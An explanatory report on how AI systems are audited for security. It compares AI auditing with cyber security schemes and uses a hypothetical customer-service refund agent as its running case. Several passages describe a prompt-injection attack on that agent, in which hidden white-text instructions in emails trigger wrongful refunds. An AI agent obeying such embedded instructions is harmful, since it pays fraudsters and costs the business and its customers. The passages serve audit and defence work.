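# The tools and institutions needed to audit the security of AI systems

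## What does an AI security audit ecosystem consist of?

An AI security audit is an independent examination of an AI system or of a company that builds or runs one. The auditor compares the evidence with requirements set beforehand and reaches a conclusion that other people can rely on. The practice borrows from older ones such as auditing company accounts, testing electrical goods, and probing computer networks for weaknesses. In all of these, the auditor depends on surrounding rules, tools and institutions.

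An AI security audit ecosystem has eight parts: requirements to audit against, testing tools, safeguards that an outsider can check, access to the system, assessors, someone who supervises the assessors, channels for reporting flaws, and demand (a reason for companies to take part). *Strengthening the AI Assurance Ecosystem*, by Partnership on AI, gives a shorter core list of criteria, methods and providers. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that campaigns for more assurance, judges present efforts "fragmented and incomplete". Anyone who tries to complete an audit will also need the other five parts.

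### The refund agent

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a retailer uses an AI agent to handle its customer-service inbox. An AI agent is a program in which an AI model chooses its own steps and operates other software. This one reads email, looks up orders and issues refunds of up to £150 without human approval. A developer trained the underlying language model, a software vendor built the agent around that model, and the retailer bought the agent and connected it to its order database and payment system.

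The retailer's buyer wants to know whether the refund agent will pay the right people the right amounts when it handles emails from real customers and fraudsters. A sales demonstration provides very little evidence of that. In *Pathways for Operationalising AI Assurance*, Resaro says buyers have no reliable, independent way to know whether a system will perform as promised in the conditions it will face. Resaro sells assurance and so benefits from making this claim, but the claim is true of the retailer's buyer if all the evidence comes from the vendor.

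An insurer needs to know how often the agent pays wrongly, how much one failure could cost, and whether a single flaw could hit every shop that runs the same agent in the same week. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) report that some insurers exclude AI-related harms altogether because the risks are novel, potentially catastrophic and poorly characterised. They expect audits to supply the missing data. This forecast comes from interested parties, since the paper advocates audits, several of its authors work for organisations that assess AI, and two work for the AI Underwriting Company.

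A regulator examines how a business behaves. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority, in *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), tells businesses that they are responsible for an agent's actions as they would be for an employee's, even when another company designed or supplied the agent. A breach can cost up to 10% of worldwide turnover. In the authority's example of a refund agent, the business should build customers' statutory rights and its own returns policy into the agent, have someone with suitable experience review its exchanges regularly, and correct it quickly if, say, it overlooks an extended returns period. This regulator would therefore look for records of testing, monitoring and repair, as well as the failure rate that an insurer needs.

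### Who does the checking

The vendor can test its own agent, the retailer can test it before buying, or the two can bring in an outsider. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the standard international vocabulary for such work, calls these first-party, second-party and third-party assessments. A first party provides the thing being examined, or is that thing. A second party has a user's interest in it. A third party is independent of the provider and has no user's interest in the thing being examined.

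A consultant whom the vendor hires and controls still does first-party work. A consumer-protection regulator counts as a second party because it represents users. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) defines a third party more loosely, as anyone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system. Read literally, that would include a vendor employee from another department. The stricter definition is the useful one for the refund agent, since the insurer and the regulator have to trust the result without knowing anyone at the vendor.

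### One audit, from claim to published conclusion

An audit starts with a claim, such as a vendor's promise that nobody can trick its AI agent into paying out money. A retailer that refuses to sign a contract without proof of that claim creates demand for an audit. Without such a customer, a law or an insurer's condition, the vendor has little reason to pay for one. Partnership on AI's *Can assurance help build AI systems that we can trust* reports that demand for independent assurance is currently low, and attributes this to an immature ecosystem rather than to indifference about risk.

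Verification means checking whether a specific claim is true. For example, an assessor could verify from payment logs that no refund above £150 left the system last quarter without human approval. ISO/IEC reserves the term for claims about events that have already happened and results already obtained. Claims about future use call for "validation", which confirms only that the claim is plausible for that use. The brochure's promise that "Nobody can trick it" covers every email that anyone will ever send. No assessor can verify that, so the parties have to turn it into something testable.

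The testable version is a requirement, and under ISO/IEC's definition the parties must set it before the audit begins. For the refund agent, the requirement might be that no email, whatever it contains, may cause a refund to any account other than the one that paid for the order. Carnahan and Phelps (2018), in *ABC's of Conformity Assessment*, a primer from the US standards agency NIST, would call this a performance standard. In their example of a water pipe, a performance standard sets the pressure the pipe must withstand, while a design standard prescribes copper of a certain gauge and so rules out a steel pipe that might work as well. They prefer performance standards where possible, and the same reasoning applies to AI, where a rule that prescribed today's filter could soon be obsolete.

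Their other household example shows why a standard's coverage matters. A standard for a coffee pot's cord doesn't make the pot electrically safe if it ignores the heating element. Similarly, a standard for the refund agent that covers only what the language model writes in a chat window leaves out the payment connection, which is the part that moves money. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) also states that "without standards we have advice, not assurance", because agreed requirements make one assessor's verdict mean the same as another's.

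The assessor then gathers evidence through an evaluation, which is a test or study of what a system can do or tends to do. In this case, the assessor attacks the agent by writing emails with buried instructions, such as an instruction in white text to refund a different card. This technique is called prompt injection. An attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system reads, so that the system follows them. Red-teaming is the practice of having people or programs act as adversaries in this way to find failures. The assessor needs a test harness, which is software that sends the emails, records what the agent does and scores the outcome. The assessor also needs access to the internal logs, a dummy payment account and a copy of the agent with the same settings as the live one.

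If 6 out of 400 emails produce a wrongful refund, the rate is only 1.5%, but a fraudster can send 400 emails in an afternoon for free.

An evaluation can stop at that number, but an audit must compare it with the requirement to produce a finding. The requirement allowed no such refunds, so the agent fails. A good finding also includes the cause. Here, the vendor had written the refund rules only into the model's instructions, where text in an email could override them.

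The vendor repairs the flaw by adding a security control, a measure that prevents, detects or limits harm. It moves the £150 limit and the check on the receiving account into the payment software, where no email can alter them. It may use code from a mitigation library, a collection of reusable safeguards. The assessor then retests with new emails, since the vendor could otherwise tune the agent to the 400 old ones. The assessor also needs a channel for reporting the flaw, because other shops run the same agent and other vendors may have made the same mistake. The usual method is coordinated disclosure, in which the assessor reports the flaw privately to those who can fix it and publishes it after an agreed time.

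Auditors are also less independent when they help fix the problems they find. In the UK government's worked example of a bias audit, the outside auditor helps the developers implement the fixes. This is practical, but an auditor who then retests the system is partly assessing its own work.

Finally, the assessor publishes a conclusion that names the version, the settings, the date, the requirement, and what the vendor had to fix. If the conclusion formally states that the agent meets a standard, it is a certification. According to ISO/IEC, such a statement gives no contractual or legal guarantee by itself. The insurer still has to decide whether to believe the assessor, and it can check whether the assessor is accredited, which means a higher body has formally found it competent and impartial. In Britain, the government has appointed one national body, UKAS, to accredit assessors. Accreditation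 is one form of supervision, and a stronger form adds inspections and penalties.

An audit's conclusion starts going out of date as soon as it is issued. Carnahan and Phelps describe surveillance, the repeated checking that keeps a certificate valid. Under ISO/IEC's vocabulary, the issuer can suspend or withdraw the certificate if the product no longer meets the requirements. An agent whose prompts change weekly needs surveillance more than an unchanging product such as a coffee pot. Yet Partnership on AI reports that customers request monitoring after deployment less than any other service.

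### Assurance and audit

Authors disagree on terminology. The UK government uses "assurance" for the whole activity of measuring, evaluating and communicating whether a system deserves trust, and lists audits among its techniques. The US telecommunications agency, NTIA, similarly defines an audit as "an assurance tool" in its *Glossary of Terms* (2024), and uses the word only for independent evaluations. Kim and colleagues also treat audit as part of assurance, and a major one. In their scheme, audits examine a system's outcomes, mostly after launch, to establish what is wrong. Assurance also covers the process behind those outcomes, continues through the system's whole life and aims at improvement.

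Kim and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers use "audit" for the wider activity. Brundage and colleagues come close to doing so, since the audits they propose include staff interviews, a review of how the company makes decisions, and continuous monitoring, most of which Kim and colleagues would classify as assurance. Sources also disagree about how audits relate to conformity assessment (the demonstration that something meets specified requirements). ISO/IEC treats an audit as one way of gathering evidence within conformity assessment, whereas NTIA considers an audit the broader of the two.

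The difference between these terms is largely one of connotation. Kim and colleagues say they chose "assurance" because it sounds proactive and voluntary. This report uses "assurance" as the broader term and "audit" for an independent examination within it, which may cover process as well as outcomes and may take place before launch. A vendor can truthfully say that its refund agent has "undergone assurance" when its own staff filled in a questionnaire, so a buyer should ask which independent party examined the agent, against which requirements, and what it concluded.

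### What "security" covers

Brundage and colleagues sort the risks that an audit should examine into four categories: intentional misuse, unintended system behaviour, information security, and what they call emergent social phenomena, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. In this report, "security" covers the first three. Their definition is narrower and includes only the protection of a system and the infrastructure and data around it.

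Misuse, unintended behaviour, and theft and tampering can all cost the retailer money. A fraudster who talks the agent into a refund is misusing it. Unintended behaviour includes refunding the same order twice with no attacker involved. Theft and tampering include copying customers' order histories through the agent, altering the returns policy it consults and, further up the supply chain, stealing the developer's model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It makes sense to audit the three together because they share controls. For example, a hard limit in the payment software caps losses from both fraud and the agent's mistakes.

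To check their four categories, Brundage and colleagues reviewed the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures. The categories covered every incident except those that did not involve frontier AI (general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best) and those that did not cause very significant harm. The second exception is a large one for ordinary firms. It would include most wrongful refunds, so a scheme designed for frontier developers may not cover the losses that a retailer cares about.

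### One product or a whole company

The audit of the refund agent is a product audit, and it can be correct in every line while misleading its readers about risk. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error: treating a part as though it stood for the whole. They describe four ways to commit it, and each has a version in the running case:

- The vendor submits its standard agent for audit and keeps quiet about a special build, with wider permissions, that it runs for one large customer.
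- The retailer raises the refund limit to £500 before Christmas, or the vendor swaps one filter for another, and the audited settings no longer exist.
- The model refuses improper requests in a chat window, but the assembled agent carries them out through a chain of individually harmless steps.
- The public interface is well defended, while the developer keeps the model's weights on poorly guarded machines. A thief who copies the weights gets the model without any of the product's safeguards.

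Brundage and colleagues report that at least two frontier developers have had AI research secrets stolen. In response, they propose company audits, which examine all of a developer's models and systems, its computing hardware, and its governance, including who may approve a release and whether staff cut corners. They also propose four AI Assurance Levels to grade how much confidence an audit supports.

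Partnership on AI, by contrast, tells policymakers that assurance matters most at the system level. The two recommendations suit different readers. A retailer could not learn from a company audit of the developer whether its own agent checks the receiving account. A government concerned about a foreign intelligence service stealing the model would learn nothing about that risk from a product audit of the agent.

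The two kinds of audit depend on each other. Brundage and colleagues exclude companies that only deploy AI from their proposal, but they hold that an audit of such a company is fully credible only if someone has also audited the underlying model. They say that frontier AI auditing in their full sense did not yet exist at the end of 2025. By that standard, even a flawless audit of the refund agent would not have been fully credible, because nobody had fully audited the developer of its model.

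### Four stages of maturity

The eight parts are not equally developed. To compare them, this reference rates them all on its own scale, shown below, which no standards body has adopted.

| Stage | What it means | Evidence that a part has reached it |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental | Trials only | A described method and results from pilots |
| In use | Routine, but each user works differently | Repeated work for real customers, beyond the inventors' own trials |
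| Standardised | Published rules make results comparable | Assessors follow the same rules, and two of them reach much the same result on the same system |
| Supervised | An outside body checks the work and can impose sanctions | A named body with the power to punish, and a record of inspections |

Kim and colleagues' assurance method is an example of the lowest stage. They tried it on a document-tagging tool in a large private firm and a tool for allocating housing assistance in a public agency, and interviewed six experts. They rightly call this early validation. The method would count as in use only once organisations unconnected with the research team had adopted it for regular work.

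Third-party assessment of frontier models had passed that point by December 2025, at least for the few developers that took part. Brundage and colleagues found that evaluators worked under custom, confidential contracts, and that their methods and effort varied substantially. A published standard would not by itself move this work to the next stage. Results are still not comparable if two assessors can both cite the standard, test the same refund agent and reach opposite verdicts.

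Financial auditing in the United States has reached the top stage. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board sets auditing standards, inspects audit firms and disciplines auditors for misconduct. But Brundage and colleagues note that the profession has continued to struggle with conflicts of interest since the reforms that created the board. The scale measures how well others can compare and police audits, so an audit can still be bad even at the top stage.

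## How is cyber security audited, and how well does it work?

Cyber security auditing is the field most similar to AI auditing, and a company that buys the refund agent will usually encounter it first. Software vendors often show corporate customers an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate and a SOC 2 report. Both concern how the vendor protects its systems and data in general, so an auditor can complete the work for either one without testing how the agent responds to fraudulent emails.

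### An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate and the chain above it

ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. Podrecca describes it in a doctoral thesis as the fourth most widespread ISO certification. A company that follows the standard lists the risks to its information, chooses measures against them, makes people responsible for those measures and checks regularly that they work. An annex to the 2022 edition lists 93 controls, such as access rights, backups and secure coding. The company can leave out any of them if it writes down a good reason.

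The company also decides which parts of its business the certificate covers. The refund agent's vendor could certify its head office and leave out the engineers who build the agent. The certificate would still be genuine, so a buyer should read the scope statement first.

To get the certificate, the vendor hires a certification body, a firm that audits companies against the standard. The auditors read the vendor's documents, then interview staff and sample records to see whether people do what the documents describe. The vendor must correct any serious gaps before the certification body issues the certificate. The certificate lasts three years, and the auditors return each year for a shorter surveillance visit.

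Even an incompetent firm can issue certificates, so a careful buyer also checks that the issuer is accredited. In Britain, the accreditation body UKAS reviews a certification body's procedures and observes some of its audits. UKAS and its counterparts abroad inspect one another under an agreement set up by the International Accreditation Forum, and each member accepts certificates from the others' territory. A customer in Germany can therefore rely on a British certificate without having heard of UKAS.

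In this chain, the vendor pays the certification body above it, which pays UKAS, which pays dues to the international body. The arrangement checks competence reasonably well, but the vendor can still take its business to a more lenient certification body. The chain also has a technical gap, since nobody in it has to attempt an attack.

### An accountant's opinion, a card-industry rulebook and two laboratories

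A SOC 2 report is an accountant's opinion on a company's controls, and Americans ask for it more often than for ISO/IEC 27001. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants wrote the criteria, which always cover security. The company may add availability, confidentiality, privacy and the correct processing of data. The company describes its system and controls, and the accountant tests the controls and lists any exceptions in the report.

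A type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date. A type 2 report also covers whether the controls worked over a period, usually three to twelve months. Suppose the vendor requires a manager to approve every new account with access to the payment system. For a type 1 report, the accountant checks that the rule and the approval form exist, so the report could be accurate even if the vendor dropped the rule the next day. For a type 2 report, the accountant picks, say, 25 accounts that staff created during the period and looks for a manager's approval of each one.

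PCI DSS is the security standard for businesses that handle payment card data. Visa, Mastercard and three other card companies founded the council that maintains it. The standard is much more prescriptive than ISO/IEC 27001 and requires, for instance, that an approved firm scan a company's internet-facing systems at least every three months. The largest merchants hire a Qualified Security Assessor for a yearly assessment, while small ones mostly fill in a questionnaire. The card companies enforce the standard through contracts. They can penalise the bank that processes a merchant's payments, and the bank passes the penalty on to the merchant.

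Common Criteria and FIPS 140 apply to products. Under Common Criteria, the maker states which threats a product resists and how, often by following a profile that governments have written for a type of product, such as firewalls. A licensed laboratory tests the claims and a national body issues the certificate, which more than thirty countries recognise. FIPS 140 covers cryptographic modules, the components that encrypt data. The US and Canadian governments run the validation programme, and US federal agencies must use validated modules when they encrypt sensitive information. Both kinds of certificate apply to an exact version, so if the maker changes the code, the new version isn't covered until the laboratory or the scheme has dealt with the change.

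| Scheme | What the assessor examines | Who assesses | Who pays the assessor | Who can discipline the assessor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 27001 | How a company manages information security, within a scope it chooses | Certification body | The company | National accreditation body |
| SOC 2 | Controls over a service that the company describes | Licensed accountant | The company | US state licensing boards and the accountants' institute |
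| PCI DSS | Systems that handle card data | Qualified Security Assessor | The merchant or payment firm | The card companies' council |
| Common Criteria | One version of a product | Licensed laboratory | The product's maker | National certification scheme |
| FIPS 140 | One version of a cryptographic module | Accredited laboratory | The module's maker | US and Canadian government agencies |

Every row ends with a body that can remove an assessor, so on paper these schemes have all reached the supervised stage.

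### Testers, scanners and numbered flaws

Auditors mostly check whether a company's staff follow rules. Penetration testers, whose work is usually evaluation rather than auditing, look for vulnerabilities in the company's systems. The company pays them to attack those systems for a fixed number of days and report what they got into.

Anyone can claim to be a penetration tester, and two British approval schemes emerged in response. CREST, a non-profit membership body that now works internationally, accredits testing firms and examines individual testers, and is funded by their fees. Through CHECK, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority on cyber security, approves firms to test government systems. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) mentions a third body, the UK Cyber Security Council, which has published a common standard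 for judging the competence of security professionals across specialisms, decades after the profession began selling its services.

A vulnerability scanner automates the simplest part of the work. It identifies the software and version on each machine and looks up the known flaws. For this to work, everyone needs to use the same name for the same flaw. These names are CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) numbers. MITRE, an American non-profit, runs the CVE programme with US government money, and several hundred organisations, many of them software makers, assign the numbers. The US standards agency NIST then adds details, such as which products are affected, to its National Vulnerability Database, which scanners and security teams use.

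Security teams use CVSS scores, from 0 to 10, to decide which flaws to fix first. FIRST, an international association of incident-response teams, maintains the scoring system. In version 3.1, which is still in wide use, the score of a flaw that does damage only within the affected component is the sum of two numbers, rounded up to one decimal place and capped at 10:

Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)]

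Ease of attack = 8.22 × route × complexity × privileges × user action

C, I and A stand for the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Each is 0 for no loss, 0.22 for a low loss and 0.56 for a high loss. The four factors in the second line also come from a short table. For example, an attack over the internet scores 0.85 for its route, and one that needs no login scores 0.85 for privileges. A flaw scores 5.9 + 3.9 = 9.8 if a stranger can exploit it easily over the internet, without a login or any action by a user, and it causes a high loss of all three. If a user has to click on something first, the score drops to 8.8. Version 4.0 (2023) replaced the arithmetic with a ranking that experts drew up, although the inputs are similar. In both versions the base score measures how bad an attack would be, not how likely anyone is to attempt it.

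Outsiders who find a new flaw normally report it through coordinated disclosure, often with a deadline of 90 days before publication. Many companies also run bug bounties, paying outsiders for each valid flaw they report. Firms such as HackerOne and Bugcrowd manage these programmes for a fee. Bounty hunters are paid only when they find something, whereas auditors are paid by clients who usually hope for a clean report.

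### Whether audits prevent breaches

The most thoroughly studied scheme is Cyber Essentials, which the UK government launched in 2014 to stop common, unsophisticated attacks. It requires five basic controls: firewalls, secure settings, limits on who can access what, protection against malware, and prompt security updates. For the ordinary certificate, a company answers a questionnaire, a board member signs it, and an assessor reviews it. For Cyber Essentials Plus, the assessor also tests the company's systems. Applicants pay, and both certificates last one year.

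Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024), commissioned by the government department responsible for the scheme, brings together much of the evidence. It cites two studies of the controls by Such and colleagues. In 2015 they analysed 200 flaws that attackers could exploit over the internet and found that the five controls mitigated 99% of them, while none were mitigated without the controls. Their 2019 study of 20 small and medium-sized firms found 137 flaws that affected at least one firm, of which the controls fully mitigated 69% and partly mitigated 29%. These studies are good evidence that the controls work when companies apply them, but they don't show whether certification makes companies do so.

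Insurance claims are a closer measure of real outcomes. According to Pye Tait Consulting, the NCSC reported that certified organisations made 80% fewer cyber insurance claims in 2022 than others with the same policy. The figure cited since then is 92%, which the NCSC attributes to the provider of the free insurance that comes with certification. At the scheme's tenth anniversary, the UK government's cyber security minister said that "we can now prove" that it works.

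The claims data can't prove that, because companies choose whether to get certified. *The Record's Trickle-down cyber economics* points out that fewer than 1% of more than 5 million eligible organisations held a certificate in early 2024. The number has grown since, and the UK government counted 38,591 certificates in the year to June 2025, but certified firms are still a small and probably unusual group.

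Selection alone could produce a large difference in claims, as a made-up example shows. Suppose the certificate has no effect. Careful firms have a 0.5% chance of making a claim in a year, and careless firms have a 10% chance. Only careful firms get the certificate, and 60% of the uncertified firms are careless. The uncertified group then claims at a rate of 6.2%, and the certified group claims 92% less often. The real difference is unlikely to be all selection, and comparing firms on the same policy removes some of the other explanations. But we can't tell from the headline number whether the certificate has a large effect, a small one, or none.

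Pye Tait Consulting surveyed 606 current and former certificate holders and 516 organisations that had never held a certificate. It didn't count successful attacks, since these are rare in any one firm and firms are reluctant to admit to them. Of the certificate holders, 82% were confident that the controls had improved their protection. However, the uncertified firms were about as sure of their grasp of cyber security as the certified ones, which Pye Tait put down to overconfidence. The certified firms were also more worried about attacks, with a concern score of 5.8 out of 10, compared with 3.7 for the uncertified firms.

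In the survey, certificate holders rated how far they would have adopted each control without certification, and the averages ran from 8.4 to 9.2 out of 10. Taken at face value, these ratings mean that the certificate changed very little. The evaluators suspect that people overestimate what they would have done anyway, and one of their interviews supports this. A large business said that Cyber Essentials had drawn its attention to 500 to 600 machines near the end of their supported life, which nobody would otherwise have been watching.

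The survey also found 53 organisations that held ISO/IEC 27001 certification but not Cyber Essentials. Of these, 42% said they met only some of the five basic controls. The sample is small, but the result makes sense because an ISO/IEC 27001 auditor can approve a company's process for choosing controls even if the company lacks some obvious ones.

*Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, by Gandal, Moore and colleagues, is the most careful attempt to separate cause from correlation. It uses a compulsory Israeli government survey that 2,020 firms answered. In the raw data, firms with more security measures had more incidents. This doesn't show that security measures cause incidents, because companies often buy security after an attack, and attractive targets buy more of it.

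To get round this, Gandal and colleagues used a 2017 government directive that made firms adopt security measures before the incidents in question. They kept only the 993 firms that knew about it. The 384 that said they had followed it fully used an average of 15.8 of the 20 security measures in the survey, and 42% had dealt with an incident in the past year. The other 609 used an average of 14.7 measures, and 49% had dealt with an incident. Dividing the seven-point difference in incidents by the 1.1-measure difference gives a reduction of about six percentage points per extra measure. In the full analysis, they also adjust for size, industry and other features that attract attackers. They estimate that for large firms that sell online and use cloud services, adopting six basic measures cuts the chance of an incident from 80% to 42%.

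This method attributes the whole difference between the groups to those 1.1 extra measures. Firms that strictly follow a 140-page directive may also train their staff better or react faster, which would make the estimate too high. The survey question also covered both successful attacks and attempted ones that a firm had to deal with. The direction of the result is therefore more trustworthy than its size. The result concerns the measures themselves, whether or not anyone audited them. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (Woods and Seymour, 2023) reviewed the wider research on such measures. The two that consistently performed best were attack surface management, which means finding and reducing what a network exposes to outsiders, and quick patching.

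There is less evidence about audits themselves. *The Information Content of Sarbanes-Oxley in Predicting Security Breaches (2018)* compares breaches with the audits of internal controls that US law requires of listed companies. Auditors had issued adverse opinions in all of the credit card breaches and in about a third of those involving insiders. Where the breach involved a portable device, they had judged the controls effective 88% of the time. Overall, an adverse opinion was associated with about 8.5% more breaches in the paper's model, which is a weak basis for setting insurance premiums. However, these auditors were looking for errors in the accounts, which a lost laptop does not usually cause.

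Results for ISO/IEC 27001 are mixed. Gandal and colleagues cite a study of Norwegian electricity grid operators that found no clear pattern in how certification affected technical security. *The stock market impact of information security* (Malliouris and Simpson, 2019) examined share prices around 145 Cyber Essentials awards and 76 ISO/IEC 27001 certifications. Prices rose after the Cyber Essentials awards and fell after the ISO/IEC 27001 certifications. Investors may have disliked the cost of the larger standard, and share prices reflect at best investors' opinions about future breaches. There is decent evidence that basic controls reduce incidents, but much weaker evidence that certification alone does.

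### How audits have failed

DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority, a company that vouches for websites' identities so that browsers can trust them. Outside auditors had certified it, but in 2011 an intruder used its systems to create more than 500 false certificates. Someone used a false certificate for Google to intercept traffic from roughly 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all in Iran. The security firm Fox-IT found that DigiNotar's critical servers had no antivirus software and shared a network domain that could be accessed with one weak password, and that its public web servers ran outdated software. Cyber Essentials would count several of these as basic failures. Browser makers, which had no role in the audit, punished DigiNotar by withdrawing their trust, and it went bankrupt within weeks.

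Companies that handle card data have also been breached after passing audits. Assessors had passed the payment processor Heartland before thieves took about 130 million card numbers in 2008. The American retailer Target passed its PCI DSS assessment in September 2013 and lost 40 million card numbers that winter to attackers who had stolen a refrigeration contractor's login. Visa removed Heartland from its list of compliant firms after the breach, and a Visa executive said that no breached company had yet been found compliant at the time of its breach. That defence is almost impossible to refute, because an investigator who searches a large company after a breach will nearly always find a broken rule. Buyers have to decide whether to trust a company before any breach, when their only evidence is the assessor's pass.

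The most serious recent case is still only an allegation. In *Delve*, an anonymous whistleblower, DeepDelver (2026), accused Delve, a start-up that sells compliance software, of inventing evidence and writing the conclusions that audit firms then signed. Cyber Matters, a blog that summarises the accusations, reports that 493 of 494 leaked SOC 2 reports were almost identical apart from the customer's name, with the same grammatical mistakes, and that all 259 type 2 reports recorded no security incidents. Customers paid as little as $6,000 to $15,000 for a package that included SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 27001, according to *Captain Compliance's The Delve Scandal*, from another compliance vendor. Delve disputes parts of the claims, according to *Mondaq's The Delve Scandal*, a commentary for lawyers and their clients.

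The clean incident record is less damning than it sounds, because it could plausibly occur by chance if reportable incidents are rare. If each customer had a 2% chance of a reportable incident, all 259 reports would be clean about once in 190 tries, but at 1% it would be about once in 13. The most important allegation is that conclusions existed before some customers had described their companies. If that is true, no audit took place. The allegations came out through a leaked spreadsheet and an anonymous post rather than through the system accountants have for reviewing one another's work. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that companies that relied on flawed certifications may themselves be liable.

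Common Criteria has nearly the opposite problem. Certification took six months to a year on average, and the cost kept many firms out, according to a 2021 survey cited in the UK government's roadmap. A vendor that rewrites its agent's prompts every week would receive a certificate for a version 25 to 50 revisions out of date.

The shared flaw databases are also under strain. In April 2025 MITRE warned that its government contract for the CVE programme was about to run out, and the US cyber security agency CISA extended it at the last moment. The National Vulnerability Database has fallen behind on submissions, which NIST (2026) reports grew by 263% between 2020 and 2025. Its staff added details to nearly 42,000 entries in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but a NIST scientist told a conference that "our ability to keep up is just not there", as *Infosecurity Magazine's NIST Drops NVD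 Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities (2026)* reports.

Since 15 April 2026 NIST has added details only to priority entries in its vulnerability database, such as flaws that attackers are known to exploit and flaws in critical software. It moved its backlog of older entries to a "not scheduled" category and may add details to some of them if resources allow. It has also stopped routinely scoring a flaw's severity when the organisation that submitted the flaw has already done so. NIST says this removes duplicated effort, but the submitter is often the maker of the faulty product, and NIST's score provided a second opinion. An auditor now needs to check where a scanner gets its data before accepting a clean scan.

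### What carries over to AI

Most of the institutional arrangements for cyber security audits could be used for AI with modest changes. Accreditation works the same way whatever the assessor tests. A type 2 report suits an AI agent better than a type 1, because an agent's behaviour over six months is more informative than its design on a single day. The advice to read the scope statement applies unchanged. The technical methods are harder to adapt, because they assume that a flaw is either present or absent in a numbered version of a program.

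CVSS has no good way to record that the refund agent's flaw was present 1.5% of the time. If a wrongful refund is treated as a high loss of integrity and no other loss, and anyone who can send an email can attempt the attack, the scorer still has to rate the attack's complexity as low or high. The guidance reserves "low" for attacks that an attacker can expect to repeat successfully. A fraudster can't count on any particular email working, but can be almost certain of a refund after sending 400, so two competent scorers could disagree. The flaw scores 7.5 (high severity) if complexity is rated low and 5.9 (medium) if it is rated high. A security team with a long queue might fix the flaw this week if it got the higher score, but leave it until next month if it got the lower one.

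Repairs are also harder to confirm. A programmer can remove a flaw from ordinary software by correcting the faulty lines, but an AI model's undesired behaviour comes from billions of numbers that no one can correct in the same way. Suppose the vendor had retrained the model to ignore instructions in emails, instead of moving the checks into the payment software. If the assessor then sent 400 new emails and none succeeded, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.75%, at the usual 95% confidence. At that rate, a fraudster who sent another 400 would have a 95% chance of getting at least one refund. This calculation assumes that fraudsters write the same sort of emails as the assessor, but they will be trying to write better ones. The vendor also can't list a fixed version in a CVE entry, so a scanner can't use the version number to tell whether a system has been repaired.

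A second problem with version numbers is that a changed prompt, tool or filter alters the agent without a new software release. The developer may also update the underlying model without the vendor or the retailer doing anything. Brundage and colleagues warn that parts of an audit conclusion can become misleading "within days or weeks". They suggest that each finding should list the conditions under which it holds and lapse automatically when one of them fails. Slow-changing matters such as governance would get periodic reviews, a major release or serious incident would trigger a new review, and software would monitor the fast-changing parts continuously. The quarterly scans under PCI DSS are an early and much less frequent version of this monitoring.

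Components that are safe on their own can be unsafe together, as when a language model passes text from a stranger's email to a payment system. Conventional systems have this problem too. Attackers got into Target's network, for example, using credentials stolen from its refrigeration contractor. But with conventional software, an engineer can usually trace in the code which component passes data to which. An AI agent chooses where to pass data while it runs, so a tester can only sample the paths the data might take.

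Many security specialists reply that people exaggerate these differences and that an AI product is mostly ordinary software. Freedom to Tinker, a blog from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, reports several versions of this view from a workshop on outside testing of AI. Lauren McIlvenny, who works on AI security incidents at Carnegie Mellon University, said that secure development practices would have removed "about half" of the vulnerabilities she had seen in AI systems. Casey Ellis, the founder of Bugcrowd, which sells the same service for AI and software, argued that finding flaws in the two is very similar. Jonathan Spring of CISA wanted organisations to manage AI vulnerabilities within the existing system for software.

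McIlvenny's estimate of half is one practitioner's impression rather than a count, and she added that AI vulnerabilities are more complex because they can be in the model or anywhere in the software around it. Even so, the reply is right about much of the refund agent. An accountant doing a SOC 2 type 2 examination can check who can edit its prompt. A penetration tester can attack the payment connection, and a scanner can find out-of-date components. The vendor's repair was also ordinary code, a limit and an account check that any competent tester can confirm. But somebody first had to discover that a line of white text in an email could override the refund rules, and none of the audits in the table above would have required anyone to try it.

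## What are AI systems audited against?

Whether an auditor tries the white-text email depends on which requirements the parties chose beforehand. Some published requirements apply to a whole company, some list security controls, some apply to a single AI product, and a few apply only to developers of frontier AI. The same vendor can pass an audit against one document and fail an audit against another, so a buyer who hears that an agent is "certified" should ask which document the assessor used.

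The parties to an audit can often choose the criteria themselves. According to Accounting Today's *Accountants well positioned to meet growing demand for AI assurance*, the company responsible for the AI system may select the criteria where no suitable ones exist. The client who orders the work then has to judge whether they fit its purpose.

### Rules for organisations

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is the AI counterpart of ISO/IEC 27001 and works in much the same way, with an annex of 38 controls. It also requires a company to assess how its AI affects people outside the company. A certification body audits the company against these requirements, under extra rules set out in ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO, 2025).

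An auditor examining the refund agent's vendor would ask who decided that the agent may pay out money, how the vendor thinks wrongly refusing a refund affects a customer, and how it handles complaints. The standard sets no maximum rate of wrongful refunds. The vendor could pass with an agent that gives in to 1.5% of hostile emails, as long as it had recorded the risk and someone with the authority to accept it had done so.

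The best-known American document is NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (version 1.0, January 2023). It divides the work into four functions: govern (set responsibilities), map (understand the system and its context), measure, and manage. Companies use it voluntarily, and Zeltser notes in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that it has no direct certification path. A vendor that describes its agent as "aligned with NIST" is usually giving its own opinion. NIST's Cyber AI Profile, a 2025 draft that connects the framework to cyber security, is also guidance.

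Formal standards usually take 18 to 36 months to go from proposal to publication, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). The report also warns that large technology companies have disproportionate influence because small firms and civil-society groups can't afford to take part. Unofficial documents that are faster to produce now serve in place of formal standards, and companies can choose whichever suits them best.

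### Threat catalogues and security controls

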